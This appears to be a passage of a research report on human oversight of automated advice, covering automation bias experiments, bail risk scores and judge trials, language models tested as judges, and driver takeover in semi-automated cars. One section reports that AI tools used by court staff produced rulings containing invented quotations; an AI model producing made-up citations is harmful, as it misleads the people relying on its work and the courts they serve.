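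People changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot to fall in between. They measured knowledge with quiz questions, familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, and experience by whether they had programmed or used AI applications. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of the chance that people changed an answer after advice from the AI.

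| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The hump fits the prediction, but the figures in the right-hand column may be unreliable. Very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The 16% for the combined index also appears to be an extrapolation. Judging by the published coefficients, it corresponds to a score of 1.0, but the highest score anyone achieved was about 0.9. At 0.9, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

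A more basic problem with reading these figures as automation bias is that a change of answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so a person who switches more often may be using good advice well. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy. Someone who is guessing should usually follow an aid they have reason to think is well tested. By that standard, many participants may have changed their answers too rarely.

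Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians (14% against 23% in the paper's summary tables, and 6.5% against 11.6% in its main comparison). The cadets also changed their answers more often when the aid had supposedly been extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

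Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason. That is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their answers. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar. In the experiment, the description of the aid's testing was no guide to its accuracy, which was random regardless of the description. The cadets' response to it would be wise in the field only if official claims about testing reflect how well a system works there. The cadets were also students with no targets to strike, though they are much closer to the job than the general public.

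### The incentive to follow

Someone who knows all this may still follow advice she thinks is wrong, because of what will happen to her if she is mistaken. If she follows an approved tool and it fails, she can blame the tool, but if she overrides it and it was right, the record shows that she rejected the correct answer.

A small model shows how far this can distort a yes-or-no decision. Let *q* be the chance, in her own judgement, that the machine is wrong. She suffers blame *A* if she accepts a wrong answer and blame *B* if she overrides a right one. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should override only if *qA* > (1 − *q*)*B*, which means

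*q* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

A person trying to minimize blame may be blamed equally for following wrong advice and for overriding right advice. She then overrides the machine whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If overriding right advice brings three times the blame, she overrides only when she is more than 75% sure that the machine is wrong, so she will knowingly follow advice that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. She is paying attention and understands the software, so more training in it wouldn't change her decision.

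Some psychological research supports the idea that blame is unequal. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action when the outcomes are the same, and leaving a recommendation in place can look like inaction. But blame can also encourage people to reject advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a human. If *B* is only a third of *A*, the threshold falls to 25%, and the reviewer will reject some advice that she thinks is probably right.

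In criminal courts, a judge's incentive to follow or reject a risk score may have little to do with the AI. Only a mistaken release can be discovered, whatever the score was, so fear of blame pushes judges to follow high scores and override low ones.

Making people accountable in general doesn't reliably make them check automated advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline-type pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of blame for overrides, which is what matters in the model. Still, it is evidence against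 relying on a warning about responsibility alone.

### What makes each error more likely

People follow a machine's advice more often when the task is difficult or time is short. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, each step up in difficulty raised the chance of changing an answer by about three percentage points. The harder rounds combined hidden features with short time limits, so the results can't show how much each contributed. When people follow advice more often under pressure, they accept more wrong advice but reject good advice less often, and which effect matters more depends on the machine's accuracy.

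Adding a second person to share the workload may not reduce errors. In Skitka's study of 144 students, half of the crews had a co-pilot to help watch the instruments, but these pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as people working alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, but real colleagues have other tasks too.

Confidence in their own ability makes people less likely to follow advice. Each additional correct answer during practice made Horowitz and Kahn's participants slightly less likely to change their answers. In one of the admissions experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target. These people became more confident in their own forecasts, while their confidence in the model's didn't change. They chose the model less often, even though its forecasts were still better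 than theirs.

Expertise gives people the knowledge to catch an error, but also the confidence to reject a correct answer. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. Among the radiologists, those with less experience were more likely to follow the wrong recommendation. But in other research, Mosier found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, perhaps because they had learned not to look after years of reliable automation.

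Claims about a machine's quality also affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers more often when told the aid had been extensively tested, and so did the cadets. Such claims are useful if they help people tell good advice from bad. A language model's confidence in each answer may not do this, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini.

### How one person can show both tendencies

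A reviewer can be prone to both following wrong advice and rejecting good advice, because the first error can only happen when the machine is wrong and the second only when it is right. Kahn and colleagues write that a high level of automation bias necessarily means a low level of algorithm aversion. This is true of a person's general willingness to follow advice, but not of the errors themselves.

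Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones overrides a fifth of them at random. She accepts 80 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects 180 of the 900 right ones. She would seem too trusting to someone who looked only at the machine's failures and too suspicious to someone who looked only at its successes. If a supervisor tells her to be more sceptical and she overrides two-fifths instead, she accepts 60 wrong answers and rejects 360 right ones. To reduce both kinds of error, she needs to get better information about individual cases or make better use of what she has.

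The same person can also follow wrong advice at one time and reject good advice at another. A person who has never seen a system fail stops checking it and misses its first errors. Once an error becomes obvious, she may lose all trust in the system and start rejecting good advice. She may also override the system on tasks where she feels skilled and defer to it where she feels lost, even if her skill doesn't predict where the system makes mistakes. For example, an officer might dispute what the software reports about a type of vehicle she knows well, but never check whether it has left anything off its list.

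## What do judges do with a risk score?

In two American trials, researchers showed judges a risk score in randomly chosen real bail cases and withheld it in the rest. Seeing the score changed few of their decisions. Whether it should have changed more depends on how good the tool and the judge are, and on what the decision is meant to achieve.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool that dozens of American jurisdictions give to their judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of rearrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent rearrest.

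A clerk could calculate the score by hand. The designers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much each fact multiplies the odds of the bad outcome, and then rounded the results to whole points. In an invented example, a missed court date that multiplies the odds by 2.1 adds two points, and an earlier violent conviction that multiplies them by 2.9 adds three.

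A second set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. The scores mean the same thing everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework to suit its resources and its tolerance for risk. Two defendants with the same scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

COMPAS is a commercial product, and its maker publishes little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. Most of what people call AI in this debate is older statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one tool in use that relies on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

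No score can settle where to draw the line for bail. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant offends if the court releases him without cash bail, *n* the chance if it demands cash bail, and *k* the harm that cash bail does, as a fraction of the harm of an offence. Cash bail then does more good than harm only if

*m* − *n* > *k*

A risk score estimates *m* alone. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and two defendants each have a 40% chance of offending if released without cash bail. If cash bail would cut the first man's chance to 10%, it is worth imposing. If it would leave the second man's chance at 40%, it would only do harm. Both men have the same risk score. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for the chances of offending with and without cash bail, though they haven't built one for any court.

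### How accurate are the scores?

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant whom police later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant whom they didn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The percentage of correct predictions would be misleading because, if only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right 95% of the time.

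A systematic review of six bail tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of tools used at sentencing, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

A tool with an AUC of 0.70 makes many errors. If courts release 1,000 defendants and police later rearrest 200 of them, a tool that flags the 200 defendants with the highest scores will correctly identify about 78 of those rearrested. It will miss the other 122 and flag 122 people who are not rearrested. This estimate assumes that the scores of defendants who are rearrested and those who are not follow bell curves of equal width. Flagging 200 people at random would identify only about 40 of those rearrested, so the tool is informative, but a judge who assumes that a flagged defendant will be rearrested will usually be wrong.

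Even these figures are based on rearrests, which reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Few studies check calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the people a tool rates at 10% risk go on to offend.

### Bail and sentencing

A bail judge mostly has to predict what the defendant will do. In some jurisdictions the law lets her consider only whether the defendant will flee or be a danger before trial, so a risk score covers most of what she has to decide.

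Judges also consider what an offender deserves and whether a sentence will deter crime. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, describes the most influential theory of how these considerations fit together, Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism". Under this theory, what the offender deserves limits how severe the punishment can be, and within that limit the judge may consider practical matters such as the risk of reoffending. A judge may send a low-risk embezzler to prison because she thinks the crime deserves it.

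Policy aims also differ, and a risk assessment tool can achieve its aim without reducing crime. Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994, and the state adopted risk assessment to keep nonviolent offenders out of prison and make room for violent offenders serving longer terms.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing judges with an algorithm is hard because, as mentioned earlier, nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. If the judge jailed him because of something his record leaves out, such as a threat he made in court, then released defendants with the same record are a poor guide to how he would have behaved.

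Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this in 2018, in the bail study where a model imitating judges outperformed the judges. Courts in their data assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because the assignment is random, the two judges' defendants should be alike on average. The records show what happened to the 90 defendants the lenient judge released. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of them to jail, and the remaining 80 can be compared with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 offend, it chose better than the strict judge.

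The method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judge jails, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about them. In their simulations, where "crime" mostly means failure to appear in court, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

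Judges made mistakes mainly with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but the additional people they jailed came from the whole range of risk. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious.

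These gains are simulated, and they assume that the court follows the algorithm and that the researchers have correctly identified what judges want. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm decide the cases where such mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to let it decide every case depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

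### Two trials of the same tool

The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a hearing whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

A decision counts as an error here if the judge releases someone who then offends or misses court, or sets cash bail for someone who would have done neither if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but its share of all cases equals the share of defendants who would do neither if released, minus the share who were released and did neither. The first share is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the PSA, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The trial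 can therefore measure the change in the judge's error rate, but not the rate itself.

The change in accuracy was close to zero for missed court dates, rearrest and violent rearrest, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A large change was unlikely because the judge's decisions changed so little. Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points, and the use of cash bail hardly changed.

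Imai and colleagues have now reported on a second trial, larger than the one in Dane County, in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision from a paper file without a hearing. The table is calculated from the published counts and percentages for both trials. In it, "release" means release without cash bail.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
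| Share for whom the PSA advised release | 64% | 65% |
| Share released by judges without the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Share released by judges with the PSA | 74% | 24% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, advice withheld | 30% | 58% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, advice shown | 24% | 52% |

The tool recommended release for nearly the same share of defendants in both places, but the Wisconsin judge was more lenient than the tool and the Utah judges were far harsher. In both trials, the advice reduced the judges' disagreement with the tool by about six points, but most of it remained. The similar reductions may be a coincidence, since the defendants and procedures differed.

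The Utah advice probably contained information that judges could use. Among people whom judges released without seeing the PSA, police rearrested 9.8% of those it would have advised releasing and 17.4% of the rest. Judges who saw the advice were more lenient, so whether showing it improved decisions overall depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues find a stronger case for showing it when they assume that cash bail does more harm.

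The PSA did not decide alone in either trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have performed in Dane County. It would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially for non-white defendants. They preferred the judge alone if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date that bail might have prevented. For violent crime, they preferred the judge even if an unnecessary cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad as an offence that bail might have prevented. The PSA was not clearly better under any weighting they tried.

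This contradicts Kleinberg and colleagues less than it seems to. The PSA's recommendation depends on the county's own threshold, and Dane County's was strict enough to recommend cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A score can rank defendants well and still lead to bad recommendations if the threshold is badly placed. Kleinberg and colleagues also used a more sophisticated algorithm than any bail court in these trials had.

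### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

Some judges may use a tool well even when judges on average do not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what happened when each judge in an American city overrode the algorithm in bail decisions. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on the random assignment of cases.

One study found that 90% of the judges it covered did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

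To find out why, Angelova and colleagues searched the case reports for facts the algorithm didn't have. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The other judges tended to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether they will misbehave. This looks like the difference between information and noise described earlier. But the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, too few to explain confidently what makes a judge good at this.

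Virginia's experience with sentencing is harder to interpret because judges there had several aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the state's new tool by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

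Judges departed from the advice in consistent ways. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted leniency, while black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Some of these departures may reflect aims other than prediction. For example, youth usually raises a risk score, but a judge may consider a young offender less blameworthy. The harsher treatment of black defendants is more troubling, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest it may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

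In a simulation where judges followed the recommendations strictly, sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but slightly more people reoffended. That would have served Virginia's stated aim better than the judges' actual decisions. The simulation may understate the extra crime because it assumed that prisoners, if free, would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to avoid this assumption.

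### When recommendations do move judges

Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail at first, then gradually returned towards their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac reported a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

But advice can have a large effect on close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an explainer that includes a Kentucky case, stresses that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions, and so the judges' information about the defendant,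 stayed the same.

Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake, so she has less to lose by making one. This fits the unequal blame discussed earlier, and it would mean that lenient advice influences judges partly by protecting them from blame.

Judges' behavior around elections is another sign that incentives matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants before trial barely changed.

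### Unequal effects by race

The argument over COMPAS and race is partly about arithmetic. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, eight of them wrongly. Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend, but the tool wrongly flags 40% of those who will not reoffend in the first group (20 of 50) and only 10% in the second (8 of 80). Except in unusual cases, no imperfect tool can equalise both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

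People can add a further inequality when they use the score. In a 2019 laboratory experiment, Green and Chen had lay participants predict defendants' risk with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made predictions more accurate, though still much less accurate than the algorithm's own. It also reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants. But participants applied the advice unevenly, which testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed. The advice raised their predictions more for black defendants and lowered them more for white ones, and this disparity appeared among high-risk defendants.

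A systematic review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk assessment worsened racial disparities, although few of the studies were of high quality. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the Dane County trial, reported no substantial effect on racial differences. It did find signs that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards higher-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. Ben-Michael and colleagues later found no significant change in the judge's accuracy for either sex, but that does not rule out a change in how the judge treated men and women.

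### Do judges rely on the scores too much?

Judges often override risk assessment tools. In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time, whereas growing complacency should have increased it. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't support some legal scholars' fear that judges will let a score replace their own thinking. They also consider the effects on bail and sentencing modest at most.

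A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, part of the evidence for that second conclusion, found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, which isn't obviously a modest effect. In a court that had been jailing half its defendants, that would lower the share to about 39%. The odds of reoffending fell by 15%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and places that adopt a tool often make other bail reforms at the same time. The null result from Dane County deserves more weight, even though it comes from interim data in one county.

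The review is probably right about over-reliance on the scores that courts have used so far. But its evidence is about how often judges follow advice, and a judge could override a third of recommendations and still accept most of the bad ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues checked for this by separating cases where the PSA advised cash bail from those where it advised release. They found no sign that seeing the advice changed how well the judge overrode it. Albright's marginal cases are the best evidence against the review, but judges in those cases may have been responding to a change in who takes the blame. That problem is different from mistaking a score for the truth and would need a different remedy.

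A crude score is also easy for a judge to resist, because she sees only a few numbers, can often see how they arose, and has her own view of the defendant. These reasons apply less to a fluent page of legal reasoning.

### Language models in the judge's office

A language model might improve on a points system because it can read the affidavits and reports that the points system ignores. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open model from 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose cash bail or release. It imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the human judge, with no significant gain in catching people who would misbehave. The test is weak evidence about current systems because it used one prompt, an old model and none of the affidavits or reports.

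In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked GPT-4o to decide an invented war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, but sympathy for the defendant didn't, whereas the human judges responded to sympathy. Some will count this in the model's favour, but it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants judges to temper rules with mercy.

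Exams are a stricter test of legal competence. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The exam requires candidates to know the law and apply it to a case. The models had done fairly well in preliminary tests, but none passed when the official examining committee marked their work, though newer models might.

All three tests put the model in the judge's place, but judges are more likely to use one for research or a first draft. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with the help of AI and that contained errors such as invented quotations. Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk in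 Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help with a draft. Both offices issued the rulings before completing their usual checks.

Two incidents can't show how often this happens, and these became known because lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes. A summary that leaves out a defendant's best argument is much harder to catch than an error in a quotation, which anyone can look up. The judge would have to read the original papers to know that anything was missing.

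## Can a driver supervise a car that mostly drives itself?

Unlike a judge, a driver can't pause to check whether the machine has missed something. Supervised driving automation (SAE Level 2) works only if the driver is already paying attention when the car makes a mistake, but she has little reason to pay attention if the car rarely makes one.

### Why a better car is harder to supervise

Psychologists knew this problem from industrial plants long before it reached cars. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers who automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable still leave those operators the tasks that couldn't be automated. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

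People are bad at watching for events that rarely happen. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's participants watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported its rare double steps. They missed more of these as time went on but still caught most of them, so Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" is too strong. A road also offers more to look at than a dial. But when a car steers and brakes for itself, almost nothing on a motorway requires the driver to act, and drivers learn this after enough uneventful miles.

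Taking over is also difficult because physical skills, especially fine timing, fade without use. Bainbridge adds that a machine usually hands over control when something is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. This may matter less for a driver who uses the system only on motorways and drives manually everywhere else.

Keeping track of the current situation is harder. Operators in manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from her phone has had no such preparation. She doesn't know that the lorry on her left has been drifting for the last minute, or that the car behind is too close for her to brake hard.

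A small model shows why a better car need not mean fewer crashes. Let *f* be the number of dangerous failures per mile and *m* the chance that the driver misses one, which is 1 − *c* in the formula used earlier for human review. If every missed failure leads to a crash, then

crashes per mile = *fm*

Suppose a car needs correcting once every 10 miles, and its driver, who has learned to expect this, misses one failure in 10,000. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. The next version needs correcting only once every 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses one failure in 100. The crash rate is the same, even though the car fails a hundredth as often. If the driver had relaxed less and missed one failure in 1,000, the car would crash only once every million miles. These numbers are invented, and the share of failures that drivers miss is hard to measure on real roads because the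 failures are so rare.

The driver may also be wrong about what the car is doing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator to Tesla, asks for mileage in five driving modes: manual driving, cruise control that adjusts to traffic, Autopilot, Navigate on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Cruise control manages the car's speed but doesn't steer. Someone who thinks Autopilot is on when only cruise control is active may let the car drift out of its lane even while watching the road carefully.

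### The four steps of a takeover

At the roadworks described at the start of this report, the driver has to do four things. She must notice that the lane markings have ended or that the car has begun to drift. She must understand that the car has lost its guide and won't correct itself. She must choose between braking and steering, depending on the lorry ahead and whether the next lane is free. Then she must act, which takes longer if her hands are in her lap.

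Researchers can time parts of a driver's return to control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists separate measures for when the driver's gaze moves, when her eyes reach the road, when her hands reach the wheel and when she intervenes. Most experiments report only the last, called the takeover time. It is measured from the car's request, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, until the driver first presses a pedal or button or turns the wheel.

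Zhang and colleagues collected 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times under different conditions. The mean was 2.72 seconds. At 62 mph (100 km/h) a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs three seconds to take over travels about 83 metres before she does anything. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 55 metres more, so she needs at least 138 metres to stop.

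The table shows averages from the meta-analysis with the distances they imply.

| Condition | Mean takeover time | Distance covered at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| High urgency (at most 8 s to a collision, or told to react fast) | 2.25 s | 63 m |
| Low urgency (at least 15 s, or no collision in prospect) | 3.95 s | 110 m |
| Nothing in the hands | 2.54 s | 71 m |
| Phone or other device in the hands | 3.61 s | 100 m |
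| Level 2 | 2.14 s | 59 m |
| Level 3 and above | 2.80 s | 78 m |

Drivers take longer to resume control partly because they are given more time. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave people no reason to hurry. So a long takeover time doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have responded sooner. The shorter times at Level 2 also don't show that Level 2 is safer, because experimenters tell Level 2 participants to watch the road, and tend to give Level 3 participants something else to do and more time to respond.

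Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable because other conditions stay the same. Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over, or 37 metres of travel at 62 mph. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Closing the eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few experiments tested this. Drivers took over one second faster on their second attempt than on their first.

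### Why real drivers may be slower

The mean of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to the drivers who crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, stress in their lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions happen to the outliers. Suppose drivers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, and their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in twenty then needs more than about 4.6 seconds and travels nearly 130 metres before touching a control. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

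A driver who takes the wheel quickly can still steer into another car, and the meta-analysis didn't cover how well people took over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025), a newer systematic review, considers both time and performance, and notes that drivers given more time to respond generally take over later but better. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least about seven seconds and that ten is adequate, in which time a car at 62 mph travels 278 metres.

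Almost all the experiments used simulators, and only five of the 129 took place in a real car. Participants in a simulator can't get hurt, and they usually know that the researchers are planning for something to happen. The second-attempt result suggests how much prior experience of the situation matters, and a driver whose car fails once in a few thousand miles is effectively always on her first attempt. However, Zhang and colleagues left out experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so a Level 2 driver who keeps a hand there might act faster than these figures suggest.

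### Failures that the car doesn't announce

A takeover request alerts the driver that she must now drive, though it may not indicate why. If the car fails without alerting her, she must first notice the failure herself, which leaves her less time to respond. If she never notices, she won't take over.

In experiments that tested the same situation with and without a takeover request, the request made drivers respond 0.58 seconds faster. The raw average takeover time was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), but the comparison within experiments is more reliable because the experiments without requests differed in other ways. The 0.58 seconds probably understates the benefit on the road, because averages leave out drivers who never respond, and people in an experiment are unlikely to miss an event for as long as a bored commuter might.

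Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request. Most of what researchers know about takeovers therefore concerns Level 3 cars, which issue such requests. But most drivers who use automation today have Level 2 cars, which may not issue them.

Bainbridge thought that no human could be relied on to handle very fast failures. She argued that if a process can fail within seconds and can't respond automatically, nobody should build it unless they can accept the consequences of failure. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the machine should shut itself down. Braking is simple for a car, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes that involved Teslas standing still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the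 reasons from its reports to the regulator, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because of a fault, as a precaution or because of something the drivers did.

### Checking the driver's hands or eyes

Carmakers know that drivers' attention wanders, so Level 2 cars monitor them. An older method measures torque, the small twisting force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. If the car detects none for a while, it shows a warning, then sounds one, and eventually restricts or switches off the driver-assistance system. A newer method uses a camera to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are directed.

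A hand on the wheel speeds up the last of the four steps of a takeover, but it is almost no evidence that the driver will notice a hazard. Someone can rest one hand on the wheel and read messages with the other, and some torque sensors can register a weight hung on the rim as a hand. Bainbridge described the same weakness in plants that made operators keep a log to hold their attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A camera can detect a phone or closed eyes, the two conditions that slowed drivers most in the experiments. But it can't show whether a driver facing the road understands what she sees, and sunglasses or poor light can make its readings less reliable.

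This favours using both. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, asks for both in its ratings of Level 2 safeguards. The ratings also cover other safeguards, such as how urgently the car warns an inattentive driver. In the first round, in March 2024, 11 of 14 systems got the lowest grade, "poor", and none got the highest. The ratings measure whether a system has the recommended safeguards, not how many crashes those safeguards prevent.

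When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it concluded that the controls and warnings for drivers were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. By then, Tesla had recalled every vehicle with Autopilot to add stronger controls. NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

NHTSA's July 2026 letter asks Tesla how the system keeps drivers engaged when the monitoring isn't issuing alerts, and which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on. The letter also lists public statements that might mislead drivers. In one, someone asked on X whether a version of FSD allowed texting at the wheel, and Elon Musk answered that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Another is a video Musk shared of a driver making espresso with his seat leaned back and the steering wheel out of reach. A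 driver who has seen these may look away because she believes she is allowed to, and a camera would then be enforcing a rule that Tesla's chief executive seems to contradict.

Tesla responds to this kind of criticism by saying it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

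### The American investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns warnings to drivers. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, so FSD relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can blind them. Tesla added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes this as nearly every Tesla made since 2016.

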